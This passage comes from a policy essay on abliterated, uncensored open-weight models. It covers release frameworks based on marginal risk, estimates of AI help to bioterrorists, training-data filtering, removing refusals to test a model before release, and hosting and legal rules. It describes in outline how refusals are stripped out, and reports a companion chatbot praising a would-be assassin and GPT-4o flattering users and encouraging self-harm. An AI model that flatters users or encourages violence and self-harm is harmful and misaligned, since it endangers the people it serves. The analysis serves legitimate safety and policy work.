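Samuel Hunter and his colleagues at NCITE, the counterterrorism research consortium, have spent much of 2026 showing people what abliterated models produce. In April they demonstrated the models to members of the House of Representatives. One of those members, Andy Ogles, said afterwards that such software could be used to "manipulate people, destroy lives" and build weapons of mass destruction. *The AI Threat We’re Not Talking About* (Hughes, 2026), which Hunter co-wrote, describes the models as enthusiastic even about the most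 malicious requests.

These demonstrations are good evidence of how the models behave. But the person typing was a researcher or someone watching one, so the demonstrations can't show how the models' enthusiasm would affect an isolated person who was half-serious about violence.

The best-known case of a chatbot encouraging an attacker involved neither an uncensored model nor technical advice. On Christmas Day 2021, Jaswant Singh Chail took a crossbow to Windsor Castle to kill Queen Elizabeth II, and police arrested him in the grounds. He had exchanged more than 5,000 messages with Sarai, a companion chatbot he regarded as his girlfriend. When he told it he was an assassin, it replied that it was impressed. The judge who sentenced him found that he had become psychotic, so it's hard to know whether he would have gone without the chatbot's encouragement.

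Glazzard and colleagues doubt that messages alone turn people into terrorists, because people tend to resist persuasion and radicalisation usually depends on friends, family and other relationships. This is a strong reason not to fear large amounts of AI propaganda, but a weaker reason not to fear a chatbot that someone has chosen to talk to every day, because the chatbot may be one of those relationships. CSIS takes that possibility seriously, but also warns that most socially isolated people never become terrorists.

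As a first step toward better evidence, researchers could give an abliterated model and its original the same conversations, then have people rate how much each one encourages the user without knowing which is which. Fafuła's finding that abliteration made two models more optimistic about shares suggests there may be a difference. The comparison needs the originals because chatbots with their refusals intact can flatter people too.

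Testing the effect on people is harder. Researchers can't ethically encourage volunteers to commit violence, but they could study a petty hostile act instead. People with a grievance against a neighbour could draft an angry letter and discuss it with either an enthusiastic model or a neutral one. The researchers would then offer to post the letters and count how many people accepted, but never send any. If the model's enthusiasm made no difference to how many accepted, it would be harder to believe that such enthusiasm drives people to murder. A clear effect would show that models can push people towards small acts of hostility, but not that they can push people towards an attack.

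Conversation records from real cases could help show whether a model's encouragement contributes to attacks. Investigators could check whether a suspect was hesitating before the model encouraged him, and whether his plans became firmer afterwards. They would also need records from people with similar grievances who received similar encouragement and did nothing. Without that comparison, an enthusiastic reply found on an attacker's laptop will look like a cause, even if thousands of other users ignored the same reply.

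Removing refusals could also do harm by removing something that discourages attackers. A refusal may come with a warning or a suggestion to call a helpline, and an uncensored model is less likely to offer either. Livelsberger went ahead despite ChatGPT's warnings, but somebody who changed his mind after a warning wouldn't appear in any record of attacks.

### Little use or poor detection?

None of the attackers described here is known to have used an uncensored model, but investigators might not notice if one of them had. A company can report a customer who asks its chatbot about bombs. With a model on a private computer, the police would have to seize the machine, look for the model and find saved conversations, which the user may have deleted. They would then have to recognise that someone had altered the model and say so publicly. In the Palm Springs case, officials didn't publicly name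 the application.

Suppose 20 attackers had used uncensored models. If each case had a 50% chance of becoming public, the chance of hearing about none of them would be about one in a million, so the lack of known cases would be strong evidence of little use. If each had a 5% chance, the chance of hearing about none would be about 36%, and the lack of known cases would be very weak evidence. Both rates are invented, and nobody knows which is closer to the truth.

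Completed attacks are better evidence than foiled plots of which models attackers use. Foiled plots tend to involve chatbots that companies can monitor, because a company's tip-off can expose a plot. After a bombing or a mass stabbing, the police usually search the attacker's devices whether or not anybody had noticed him before. Of the four completed attacks described here, three involved ChatGPT and one involved an application that officials didn't identify. The sample is tiny, and these cases became known partly because ChatGPT is famous, but it suggests that attackers in 2025 mostly used whatever was popular.

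All four attacks also happened before or very soon after Weidmann released his tool. Hadley points out that arrests and prosecutions reflect what people were doing months or years earlier, so an attacker who downloaded an uncensored model in 2026 might not appear in a public court document until 2027 or later.

Police forces could shorten the delay by recording which models they find on suspects' devices, whether someone had removed the models' refusals, and what the suspects asked. They would need to do this in every serious case, including those where they find no AI, because otherwise nobody could tell whether attackers use these models more than other people do.

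## How should the evidence bear on releasing a model?

Uncensored models usually reach the public after a company publishes the weights of a model that refuses harmful requests and somebody else removes the refusals and publishes the result. Modified copies of GLM-5.3 appeared within days of its release.

If a company publishes a model's weights, an uncensored version will probably follow, because nobody has found a way to make refusals survive in public weights. That version is unlikely to be much more capable than the original, since removing refusals adds no knowledge. A company deciding whether to publish should therefore judge its model as if the refusals were already gone. Tse and colleagues take this view, and their framework allows unrestricted release only if the risk would still be acceptable after someone had uncensored the model or trained it for harm.

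### Marginal risk as a test for release

Since 2024, arguments about open release have mostly concerned marginal risk, the risk that a release adds to what existing models and published material already pose. Kapoor and colleagues set out their version of the idea in February 2024. In July, the US Commerce Department's NTIA (2024) applied the idea in a report on open models, and the *International AI Safety Report* (2025) described a high-level consensus in its favour.

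NTIA counted a risk as marginal only if it met three conditions:

1. The risk is greater with open weights than with closed ones.
2. It is greater for large general-purpose AI models than for smaller models or other technologies, such as search engines.
3. It is greater for models that developers have yet to release than for open models already in circulation.

This test is demanding because a risk that fails any one of the comparisons is excluded. A chatbot that recites an encyclopaedia does no more than a search engine. One that writes convincing scam emails does more than a search engine, but perhaps no more than a closed chatbot. NTIA found it hard to assess which risks met all three conditions, and recommended that the government monitor open models without restricting them. Nextgov's *NTIA advocates open AI model weights in report to White House* (2024) quotes NTIA as explaining that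 "quantifying the marginal risks and benefits is extremely difficult".

Outside researchers mostly study models that are already public, so evidence strong enough to justify holding a model back may appear only after its release. NTIA acknowledged this problem and also warned that the existence of equally unsafe systems doesn't make it wise to distribute another one.

Kapoor and colleagues acknowledge that their six-step framework offers no way to weigh the added benefits of a release against the added risks, ignores what is lost by withholding a model, and can't cover dangers that nobody has thought of. A developer who follows it may therefore still not know whether to release a model.

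Later proposals try to turn the analysis into a decision about release. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) recommends tiers of openness that depend on demonstrated safety and the context of the release. Transformer's *Can open-weight models ever be safe?* argues for stricter conditions as models become more capable, perhaps ending with weights that only verified users can obtain. Tse and colleagues sort models into three zones: full release, restricted or staged release, and suspension. They would set the danger threshold lower for an open model than for an equally capable closed one, since the developer can't monitor an open model's users or cut them off. They also make the threshold depend on society's defences, so a model too dangerous to release one year could be acceptable the next.

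The framework's rules rely on developers' holistic judgment, though, so two honest developers could put the same model in different zones. Three of the framework's eight contributors work for Z.ai, which publishes the GLM models, so a company the rules would restrain helped write them.

### Choosing the baseline

A model's marginal risk depends heavily on what it is compared with. Suppose that, on the ten-point scale for camera repairs, a web search scores 4, the best existing open model 6, a new open model 7 and the best closed model 8. The new model adds three points to published material, one point to existing open models, and nothing to closed ones.

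| Baseline | What the comparison measures | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Published material | The help AI gives someone who would otherwise have none | Most people already have some AI |
| Existing open models | What this release adds for someone who wants an unmonitored model | A gradual rise over many releases |
| Closed models | What open weights add for someone who could use an ordinary chatbot | Refusals, monitoring and closed accounts |

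A new open model should be compared with whatever a person would have used if the company hadn't published it. For someone who can get past a closed chatbot's refusals and doesn't mind being monitored, that is the closed chatbot. Most of the attackers known to have used AI in 2025 seem to have been in this group. For a more cautious person, it is the best open model that has already been uncensored. Kapoor and colleagues warn against assuming that closed models are safer without checking how well their safeguards work.

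A developer can't know which people will misuse its model, so it should make all three comparisons. In late 2026, the comparison with existing open models usually deserves the most weight, because anyone can already download and uncensor those models. The comparison with published material, which people make when they bring up *The Anarchist Cookbook*, is more informative about AI in general than about any one release.

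### A worked example

Suppose that 100 people attempt some harmful project and 2% of them would succeed without a model. The base rate is invented, since nobody knows the real one. For the effect of a model, take Hong and colleagues' estimate that AI multiplied success at a typical laboratory task by 1.42, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. The number of added successes is then:

people × base rate × (ratio − 1) = 100 × 0.02 × 0.42 = 0.84

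So two successes become 2.84, with an interval ranging from 0.52 fewer successes than before to 3.24 more.

Suppose half of the 100 could already use an equally capable model. The release would change nothing for them, so the expected addition would halve to 0.42, with a range from 0.26 fewer to 1.62 more. If all 100 could already use such a model, the expected addition would be zero, however dangerous the model was.

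The release might also change how many people try. If ten more people tried because the model made the project look feasible, and nobody had an equal model before, the number of extra successes would rise from 0.84 to about 1.12. The calculation counts successes without measuring their harm. An extra 0.84 successes would matter far more if each were an epidemic than if each were a petty fraud.

The ratio may not carry over to other projects. It compares the closed models of mid-2025 with the internet without AI, for paid beginners doing harmless work in a well-equipped laboratory. Other tasks give very different figures. In tests by Zhang and colleagues, models made no real difference to one long virology task but raised scores on a set of virology questions more than fivefold.

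Most projects have several stages. If a model multiplied success by 1.42 at each of three stages, it would multiply success at the whole project by about 2.9. But Hong and colleagues' pooled estimate for completing all three core tasks was only 1.32, with an interval from 0.69 to 2.35. Their participants did the tasks separately rather than as one project, and Hong and colleagues caution against using the result as a worst case.

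The ratio also can't stay the same at every base rate. If 80 of the 100 people would have succeeded anyway, multiplying by 1.42 would give 114 successes. The ratio has to be smaller for an easy project and could be much larger for a very hard one.

### From test results to expected deaths

Righetti (2025) made a much fuller calculation of this kind in *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, a report for the research organisation GovAI. It concerns a lone attacker, or a very small group, who engineers a virus to start an epidemic. Righetti's model combines six estimates:

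- how many people have a given level of training
- what share of them could make the virus in a laboratory
- how likely the authorities would be to catch or stop them
- what share would try in a given year
- how likely an attack would be to grow into an epidemic
- how many people the epidemic would kill

Righetti estimated skill and intent separately for about 150,000 people with doctorates in laboratory biology, 20 million with science or engineering degrees, and 200 million others. He then adjusted the estimates for a hypothetical AI system that had passed two tests. In a randomised trial, it had enabled an extra 10% of science graduates to make a virus as complex as influenza, and a panel of experts had judged its attack plans satisfactory. He also assumed that the system would double the share of science graduates who try, from 0.03 to 0.06 per million. Six subject experts and five superforecasters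 reviewed the work and gave their own estimates.

| Estimate | Before | With the hypothetical AI |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly chance of such an epidemic, Righetti | 0.15% | 1.0% |
| Yearly chance, reviewers' median | 0.1% | 0.6% |
| Expected deaths a year, Righetti | 2,000 | 14,000 |
| Expected deaths a year, reviewers' median | 2,000 | 8,000 |

The 14,000 deaths are an average over many imagined years. In about 99 years out of 100, no such epidemic would happen, and in the remaining year one might kill millions. Righetti puts the cost of the 12,000 additional deaths at around $100 billion, enough to count as severe harm under OpenAI's safety policy.

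These numbers are very uncertain. Righetti's 90% range for deaths with the AI system runs from 1,200 to 305,000, and the reviewers' range is about as wide. Their medians are close to his, but they were reviewing his analysis, so their estimates aren't fully independent of it. No public trial has found a gain as large as the one he assumes. Active Site's trial, which Righetti helped to run, found no gain in the share of people who completed the core tasks, though it was too small to rule out a gain of about ten percentage points.

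The risk model is still useful for release decisions because people who use it have to say which number they disagree about. Someone who thinks the danger is overblown may believe that very few people would attempt an attack, or that few attacks would grow into epidemics, and neither belief depends on how well a chatbot explains biology.

Righetti assumed that nobody adds further safeguards, which fits an uncensored open model better than a supervised closed one. But his total of 12,000 additional deaths is the effect of the capability existing, not of one company's release. If nine in ten potential attackers could get equally good help elsewhere, a release would account for about 1,200 of those deaths. Even that smaller number would be a strong reason not to publish.

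### When small steps add up

Suppose each new open model is 5% more capable than the best one already public, and every developer truthfully reports that its release adds little. After ten releases, the best open model is about 1.63 times (1.05¹⁰) as capable as the best one was at the start, although nobody decided on an increase that large and no single release would have looked alarming.

This is why Wallace and colleagues said developers should consider absolute risk as well as marginal risk. Tse and colleagues want developers to check periodically whether the accumulated progress calls for a different threshold.

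A single developer can't stop the series, because if the sixth company holds its model back, the seventh can still publish. But all ten companies could use that argument to justify publishing, and together they produce the whole rise. This gives developers a good reason to agree on a common limit rather than ignore the total.

Another reply is that a 63% rise in capability needn't mean 63% more harm. An attacker may still lack materials or practice, and defences may improve. But harm could also rise faster than capability. In the ten-step camera repair, making each step a tenth more accurate more than doubled the chance that every step was correct.

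Comparing every release with what was public on some fixed date would show how much capability had risen in total, but the latest developer would take the blame for everyone's progress. Eventually even a release that added almost nothing would fail. A ceiling on capability is fairer. If the ceiling were twice the capability of today's best open model, and each release were 5% more capable than the last, the fifteenth would be the first to exceed it, and its developer would have to stop. But once one company has released a model above the ceiling, the others achieve little by staying below it.

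Developers therefore need to ask both what a release adds and whether the resulting level of risk is acceptable. *A Safe Path to Open Weights*, which explains the release policy of the US developer Thinking Machines, calls a finding that a model doesn't advance dangerous capabilities "important but not sufficient".

### Mistakes that nobody can undo

A company that hosts its own model can correct a bad release. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an update to GPT-4o in April 2025. Outside testers found that the model flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm, so OpenAI went back to the previous version. It couldn't have done the same with gpt-oss-120b, which people were downloading over three million times a month.

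When the evidence is unclear, a company has a reason to wait, because it can publish a model later but can't take back a model it has published. Waiting also does some permanent harm, since a researcher who needs the model this year can't recover the time lost to the delay.

The danger from a released model can change over time, even though the release can't be undone. A model from 2023 matters less once people can download much better ones. It can also become more dangerous for a while if somebody finds a way to get more out of it than its developer's tests did. Casper and colleagues say that researchers don't understand this hidden capability well in open models. A developer should therefore ask what people could do with the weights both on the day of release and in a year or two, with better tools.

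Open models have substantial benefits. A hospital can run one without sending patient records to another company. Scientists can repeat an experiment on exactly the same model, which they can't do with a closed model once its owner withdraws it. Kapoor and colleagues estimated that the computing needed to train Meta's Llama 2 models cost around $6 million, which a small firm that builds on them doesn't have to spend. They add that some research needs the training data as well as the weights. Researchers learned how shallow refusals are only because they could examine open weights, as Thinking Machines points out, but the same research also gave people abliteration.

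NTIA applied the word "marginal" to benefits too. If a new model adds little risk because a similar one is already public, it probably adds little benefit for the same reason. Cases where the two differ deserve the most thought. It is easy to justify releasing a model that is much better than its rivals at Swahili but no better at virology, and harder to justify releasing one that is better mainly at writing exploits, even though defenders would also want it.

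### Testing a model without its refusals

The most useful step a developer can take before release is to remove the model's refusals and test what it can do. OpenAI did this with gpt-oss, and Casper and colleagues knew of no other leading open model whose developer had reported such a test before release. Thinking Machines has since reported one for Inkling, which it released in July 2026. It trained versions of the model to comply with harmful requests, then tested them on weapons and hacking. These versions gave no uplift beyond that of open models already available. Four outside organisations also tested Inkling before release, and Thinking Machines concluded that publishing it was unlikely to add material risk.

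*A Safe Path to Open Weights* gives these conclusions without scores, so a reader can't tell how close the comparison was. Attackers could also do more than train a model to comply. They could train it on specialist data, merge it with another model or give it better tools, and Casper and colleagues say no existing set of tests covers the full range of alterations. Even if a model passes the tests, the result is therefore only a lower limit on what people could do with the weights.

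These tests are still far better than counting how often the released model refuses, because users can easily remove its tendency to refuse. They also cost little compared with training a leading model. The larger problem is that a developer who wants to publish chooses the tests and interprets the results. Giving outside testers the full weights would help, as would announcing beforehand what result would stop the release. Thinking Machines hasn't yet set such conditions but says it plans to.

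Developers could also make predictions that others can check. The Belfer Center's *A Pre-mortem on The First Major AI-Enabled Terrorism Event* ends with nine falsifiable predictions about how such an attack may happen. A company could similarly predict how well the best uncensored version of its model will score a year after release. If the prediction were much too low, the company would have reason to distrust the same tests next time.

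### Leaving dangerous material out of the training

If a model never learns something, removing its refusals can't reveal it. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested this idea in *Deep Ignorance* by training several models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion parameters. Some learned from ordinary text, and others from text with documents about biology that could help with weapons filtered out. Software flagged documents containing suspicious terms, and in one version of the filter a small AI model then checked some of them to keep harmless ones. The filtering took less than 1% of the computing used for training.

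The filtered models had much less knowledge of the dangerous subjects but did as well as the others on unrelated tasks. The team then tried to teach them the missing material, but the filtering was still effective after training on 300 million fragments of relevant text, about as much as 2,000 books. Earlier safeguards, which developers add after the main training, had failed after at most a tenth as much training.

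This is the most promising result for anyone worried about uncensored models, but the models were small, and even the unfiltered one got only 50% on the main test, where guessing would get 25%. Casper and colleagues note that the filter removed many harmless documents. They add that thousands of steps of retraining may take minutes and cost tens of dollars, so the main obstacle for an attacker may be collecting the right text, and nobody knows how hard that is.

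The filtered models could also use dangerous information when somebody supplied it, and a search tool could supply it automatically. Novices search for information on a subject less well than experts do, and the same may be true of models, but Casper and colleagues knew of no direct test. None of the defences that O'Brien and colleagues tried withstood an attacker who both retrained the model and supplied it with documents.

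Other results on filtering are mixed. Halving some of the biology text in gpt-oss's training data did little to weaken the model. Casper and colleagues conclude that filtering works best on whole fields of science and engineering, and less well on narrow topics and simple tendencies such as abusive language.

Hacking may be especially hard to filter out. According to The Next Web's *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (2026), Moonshot removed cyberattack material from the model's training, and its score on a hacking test fell from 90.5% to 81%. The share of tasks it failed doubled, from 9.5% to 19%. But the previous model had scored only 33%, so the filtering cancelled about a sixth of the improvement. A model that is good at programming can probably work out much of the missing material for itself. Thinking Machines suspects that biology is different because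 much of it rests on particular experimental findings, which a model has to read somewhere.

### Releasing in stages, or not at all

A company can also widen access gradually. Tse and colleagues describe how Z.ai first let vetted security partners test GLM-5.3, then offered the model through its own service, and published the weights last. Thinking Machines suggests a stage in between, in which customers retrain a model that stays on the company's computers. The company can watch what they do and cut them off. (It sells a service of this kind.)

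Each stage is valuable only if defenders use the time to fix flaws and researchers use it to study misuse while the company can still see it. NTIA's report notes that research on social effects generally takes weeks or months, and sometimes years. Thinking Machines wants the stages to move fast enough for the lessons to remain relevant, which will often mean moving on before such research is finished. People planning serious misuse may also wait for the weights, so a trial period without serious misuse is only mildly reassuring.

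Technical methods for sharing a model without giving up control of it are immature. One idea is to publish an encrypted model that works only with its developer's help. Casper and colleagues report that existing methods can handle models with tens of millions of parameters, but the largest open models have more than a trillion.

The remaining option is to keep the weights private. OpenAI withheld the full version of GPT-2 in 2019 because it feared misuse, according to Axios' *Mira Murati's Thinking Machines debuts first AI model* (2026), and released it nine months after announcing it. A company that withholds its weights gives up the benefits of openness, and the delay it gains lasts only until another developer publishes an equal model. If that happens after four months, the delay could be very useful against software flaws, which defenders can fix in the meantime, and nearly useless against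 a danger that nobody has a defence for.

A company with the strongest open model therefore has much more influence over the risk than one whose model is a year behind. Tse and colleagues would reserve the heaviest testing for models that exceed the best closed ones, apply standard tests to those that match them, and require much less testing for those well behind. This seems right, provided that someone also tracks the total risk.

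### Publishing an uncensored version

Someone who uncensors a model faces a different decision, because the weights are already public and uncensoring them adds only convenience. An eleventh uncensored version of a small model changes almost nothing when ten already exist. If none exist but somebody else would publish one next week, publishing now makes it available a week earlier.

The largest models are different. According to Tse and colleagues, retraining them takes substantial computing power and expertise. The first good uncensored version of one could therefore matter a great deal, and its maker has less reason to think that somebody else would have made one anyway.

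If the original model refused most harmful requests, as GLM-5.3 did, publishing an uncensored copy mainly helps people who don't know how to get around those refusals.

Many legitimate users don't need every refusal removed, and Perplexity's version of a DeepSeek model shows that retraining can target one kind. Abliteration may not be selective enough to do this, because there is evidence that changing different refusal directions has much the same effect on how readily a model refuses overall. A maker who retrained a model to write dark fiction but kept its refusals about weapons would give novelists most of what they want and give much less help to anyone planning an attack.

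## What do hosting platforms and the law allow?

Anyone who uncensors a model could leave its refusals about weapons in place, but hardly any law requires this. The closest laws concern instruction manuals, where the test is mainly the distributor's intent in American law and the text's content in British law. Neither test fits a model well, so the websites that host the files make many of the decisions about what to allow.

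### Manuals in American courts

The First Amendment to the US Constitution protects most writing about violence, including writing in favour of it. In *Brandenburg v. Ohio* (1969), the Supreme Court held that a state can punish someone for advocating lawbreaking only if the person is trying to bring about imminent lawless action and is likely to succeed. A book rarely meets that test, because somebody may read it years later.

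Instructions can lose First Amendment protection more easily than opinions. In 1993 a contract killer in Maryland murdered three people after studying *Hit Man*, a handbook published by Paladin Press, and the victims' families sued Paladin. In *Rice v. Paladin Enterprises, Inc.* (Luttig, 1997), a federal appeals court held that the First Amendment doesn't protect a publisher who deliberately helps people commit crimes, even if the help is a book sold to strangers.

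Paladin had made the court's decision unusually easy by conceding that it had meant to help criminals and had helped this one. It did so to get a ruling on the constitutional question alone. Luttig accepted that the First Amendment may sometimes protect a publisher who merely foresees or knows that readers could misuse a book, and most publishers would say that describes them. The Supreme Court declined to hear the case. According to IBPA's *First Amendment Takes a Hit in Paladin Press Case*, Paladin's insurer then decided not to risk a jury trial, and Paladin withdrew the book. So no jury decided what a publisher who denied any criminal purpose would owe.

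Congress made some bomb-making lessons a crime in 1999, after proposals had failed in two earlier Congresses. According to the Congressional Research Service, the law forbids people to teach or distribute information about making or using a bomb or a weapon of mass destruction if they intend someone to use it in a violent federal crime. It also forbids them to give the information to a person they know intends to use it that way. The maximum sentence is 20 years. The Justice Department had advised Congress that the Constitution would seldom allow a broader ban, because the government generally can't punish people for passing on truthful information they obtained lawfully, even if it is dangerous.

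The court's ruling and the 1999 law are both hard to apply to people who publish uncensored models, because they usually have no particular crime or criminal in mind. Weidmann, who wrote the popular tool for removing refusals, accepts that criminals use these models, but accepting that is different from intending it. A maker who advertised a model to would-be bombers would face much more legal risk.

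A company that sells access to a model could learn what a customer is planning, but only by checking what the customer types. If it keeps no record of what customers type, it will seldom know enough to be guilty, so the law gives sellers a reason not to check. American courts can treat deliberate ignorance as knowledge, but prosecutors would have to show that the seller strongly suspected a crime and avoided finding out.

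One precedent Luttig cites is an appeals court's refusal to give First Amendment protection to people who distributed a program for recording and analysing illegal bets, because the program was so closely tied to the crime. That case fits a model better than a case about a book does, since a criminal uses a program instead of just reading about what to do. But the betting program had one obvious use, while people use the same uncensored model to write novels, test security and commit fraud.

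### Possession in Britain

Britain doesn't require proof of a criminal purpose. Under section 58 of the *Terrorism Act 2000*, it is an offence to collect or possess information "of a kind likely to be useful" to a terrorist. Viewing such information online has also been an offence since 2019. The maximum sentence is 15 years. A reasonable excuse is a defence, and the Act's examples include journalism, academic research and not knowing what the document contained. In 2009 the House of Lords, then the highest court, held that the information must be of practical help to a terrorist, but that prosecutors needn't prove the defendant was one.

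Prosecutions over *The Anarchist Cookbook* have had mixed results. In 2011 the Court of Appeal upheld the conviction of a man who had sold discs of collected material under that title. In 2017 a jury acquitted another man, who said he had printed part of the book for a university role-playing game. Police still bring similar cases over other material. *Teen sentenced over bomb-making video and weapons* (Langford, 2026) reports that a 14-year-old boy got a three-year community sentence after pleading guilty to having a weapon and a bomb-making video, and to racist vandalism. *Man accused of having IRA manual on his mobile phone* (Anglo Celt, 2026) describes a charge against a 22-year-old, whose case was still in its early stages.

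It is much less clear whether someone who downloads an uncensored model possesses such information. The Act covers electronic records, and a model's weights resemble a compressed document in that neither can be read without a program. But the weights contain no page about bombs that a prosecutor could show a jury. The model generates an answer when prompted, and the answer may differ each time.

Removing a model's refusals mainly changes which requests it answers and adds no knowledge, so a law about content can't easily distinguish the uncensored version from the original. If the uncensored file counts as a record useful to terrorists, so does the original that Google or Alibaba published, and everybody in Britain who has downloaded that original would need a reasonable excuse.

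The law is easier to apply to a model's answers. A user who asks for bomb-making instructions and keeps the reply has made a record, much like someone who downloads a manual, and many chat programs save conversations automatically. The prosecution would still have to show that the reply was of a kind that could help a terrorist. A confident but useless answer might not meet that test, so a model's mistakes could help its user in court.

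### What Hugging Face forbids and what it removes

Hugging Face's content policy prohibits material designed to disrupt systems, gain unauthorised access or generate malicious code, but not uncensored models as such. Stokel-Walker points out that a model whose safeguards have been removed wasn't necessarily designed for attacks, which leaves the company to decide which uncensored models break its policy.

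In early October 2026, Hugging Face removed a version of GLM-5.3 whose name advertised it for offensive cyber operations. The same maker's other models stayed up, including another abliterated version of GLM-5.3 that the maker said refused only 7.5% of harmful requests. Users had to accept conditions before downloading that version. Stokel-Walker also found models from other makers with equally explicit descriptions. One maker said its model was built for offensive cybersecurity and had produced working ransomware in tests. Hugging Face didn't answer when he asked why it had removed one model and left the others.

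The removed model seems to have been about as capable as the one that stayed, since both were altered copies of GLM-5.3. The obvious difference was its name. A name is a weak basis for a safety rule, because a maker can change it in a minute. It also isn't good evidence of a bad purpose here, since "offensive security" is the ordinary term for the work of people companies pay to test their defences.

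The company may have had reasons it didn't share, such as a complaint or a breach of the original licence. Its policy also lets it remove content and close accounts, according to *Hugging Face Content Policy*, a record kept by ConductAtlas, a website that tracks companies' terms. ConductAtlas says the company can also act case by case against models outside the categories the policy lists. The record shows no change in the policy between August and 21 October, so the company apparently removed the model under its existing rules.

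Alan Woodward, a cybersecurity expert at the University of Surrey, told Stokel-Walker that the site is "a natural magnet for the bad guys". He agreed that determined criminals could remove safeguards themselves, but saw a difference between that and offering the resulting models to everyone. Catherine Flick, a professor of ethics and games technology, thinks the benefits of such models don't outweigh the risks, according to 何 (2026), in *Hugging Face遭揭露藏網絡攻擊AI模型 開源安全風險浮現*. Arditi wants research into ways for people to customise a model without removing all its safeguards. That would suit hosts quite well, because they could treat a model that writes dark fiction differently from one that answers everything, though they would have to test the models to tell them apart.

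In September the chip company Nvidia agreed to buy Hugging Face for $12.9 billion. Huang (2026), in *NVIDIA to Acquire Hugging Face*, promised that the site would remain open to models "from every model builder", but he didn't say whether that includes people who remove refusals from models. Inside the Suits (2026), in *NVIDIA buys Hugging Face*, expects the sale to close in the first half of 2027, so it is too early to blame or credit Nvidia for what the site removes.

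GitHub, by contrast, bans content that directly supports an unlawful attack already causing technical harm, if the content had no legitimate purpose before the abuse began. It also aims to make restrictions on dual-use material temporary and lets owners appeal. The rule makes sense when criminals use the site to deliver malware, because GitHub can see the abuse and stop it. It would do little about models, because a host can't see what people do with a file after they download it.

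### What developers, hosts and sellers must do now

The EU's AI Act places its main duties for general-purpose models on their providers. A developer that publishes weights under a free and open licence is exempt from some of the paperwork. It loses that exemption if the model poses systemic risk, which the Act presumes for any model trained with more than 10²⁵ calculations. The developer must then also assess and reduce serious risks and report serious incidents.

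People who modify a model can become providers too, but European Commission guidelines from July 2025 say that, as a rule of thumb, the modification must use more than a third of the computing that went into training the original. The MIT hackathon team put the cost of training Llama-2-70B at about $5 million and the cost of uncensoring it at $200. If cost is a fair guide to computing, a modification would have to cost about $1.7 million to reach the threshold, more than 8,000 times the cost of uncensoring the model. The threshold makes sense for identifying companies that have built something substantially new, but nearly everyone who removes a model's refusals will fall below it.

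A website that only hosts other people's models comes under the EU's Digital Services Act and is not normally the models' provider. The Act requires hosts to let people report illegal content and can make them liable if they know about it and leave it up. An uncensored model isn't illegal in itself, so a person who reports one may not be able to point to a breach of the law. Companies that sell access to a chatbot must tell customers they are dealing with an AI, but the AI Act has no general rule requiring chatbots to refuse dangerous requests.

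The United States has no equivalent federal law. Leading AI companies' safety commitments to the White House are voluntary and cover only the companies that sign them. A 2025 California law requires the largest developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risks, and developers of the most powerful models to report serious safety incidents. It applies to models trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations, ten times the European figure. New York has passed a similar law. Neither law targets hobbyists who alter someone else's model or the sites that host the results.

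Australia has gone furthest in regulating hosts. Its *Online Safety (Designated Internet Services—Class 1A and Class 1B Material) Industry Standard* (2024) is binding and covers "model distribution platforms". These are sites whose purposes include offering machine learning models and which let users upload them. The regulator, eSafety, compares such sites to app stores and calls them gatekeepers. It says Australians have downloaded models from sites like Hugging Face and used them to create sexual images of children.

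After eSafety raised concerns, Hugging Face changed its terms. Anyone who uploads a model must now take steps to minimise the risk that people will use it to generate child sexual exploitation or pro-terror material. According to SBS's *Deepfake 'nudify' services used by thousands of Australians blocked by government*, the company must enforce these terms if it learns of breaches, or face fines of up to A$49.5 million.

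Read literally, the new term would rule out many uncensored models. The two in Tech Against Terrorism's pilot answered nearly every request, and their makers had apparently done little to minimise that risk. Yet thousands of such models remained on Hugging Face in 2026, so the company either reads the term narrowly or makes little effort to find violations. The Australian rule also covers only certain kinds of material, so a model for stealing passwords wouldn't breach it.

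In a letter included in eSafety's *Log 200 Document Set* (2026), GitHub argues that it isn't a model distribution platform, because it wasn't designed for files as large as models and blocks any over 100 mebibytes. That is a fair point about models, but a program that removes their refusals can be tiny, so a rule limited to model distribution platforms wouldn't cover it.

### Should hosts have to do more?

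A law could require hosts to remove models whose makers advertise them for crime, or to test powerful uncensored models before listing them. The simplest version would rely on makers' own labels, since many now call their models "uncensored" or "abliterated", but makers would quickly drop those labels if they led to removal. Hosts would then have to test which requests a model answers, and compare it with the original model to find out whether someone had removed its refusals or the original rarely refused either.

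A site with over three million models can't realistically test them all. But most of the added risk probably comes from the first good uncensored versions of very large models. Only a few such models appear each month, and a host could hold each one back for a few days while somebody tested it.

Hosts would also have to look for repackaged copies, which can otherwise stay up after the original is gone. 10a Labs found that three accounts had made about half of these copies, which may make them easier to find. If those accounts stopped, others would probably take over in time.

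The main objection is that people will go elsewhere, as has already happened with image models. Civitai, another model-sharing site, banned models of real people in 2025 under pressure from payment companies. Its users organised on the chat service Discord to save the models and uploaded more than 5,000 to Hugging Face, according to 404 Media's *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People*. A year later, seven of nine leading image tools on Hugging Face undressed a woman in response to a plain request, in a test described by Stan (2026) in *Hugging Face hosts the AI that undresses people, report finds*.

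The Civitai case shows that one site's ban can fail when a bigger site takes the files, but not what would happen if the biggest site banned them. Some people would follow the files to an obscure forum, but others would lose interest, and those who gave up would probably include more curious teenagers than committed attackers. Removal should work best on the largest models, which are also the ones most worth removing. People can share a small model almost as easily as a film, but one with 763 billion parameters takes up hundreds of gigabytes, and somebody has to pay to store and send it.

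### Checking customers

Few people can run those models at home, so most who want one will use a paid service or rent the hardware. A law could require sellers to verify customers' identities, as banks do, before giving them access to a powerful model that doesn't refuse. The seller could cut off a customer who asked for help with an attack, and the police could identify them. Anthropic already vets the organisations that use its unrestricted cybersecurity model, though vetting a company is easier than checking thousands of individuals.

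Some customers would lose privacy that they have good reason to want, because a company that holds their names and questions can leak both. As a compromise, the company could check identities but keep only the conversations that an automatic filter flags. That would protect most customers, but the company would have to scan every message as it arrived and trust the filter.

The rule would also need to cover companies that rent out computers. Otherwise a customer refused by one service could rent a machine and run the same model on it. Cloud companies generally know who pays them but not what their customers run, and making them inspect it would affect hospitals and banks that have nothing to do with uncensored models. Some customers would also move to sellers in countries without the rule. Identity checks would still stop the least determined abusers, and they are more promising than trying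 to control small models already on people's laptops.

### Leaving it to the criminal law

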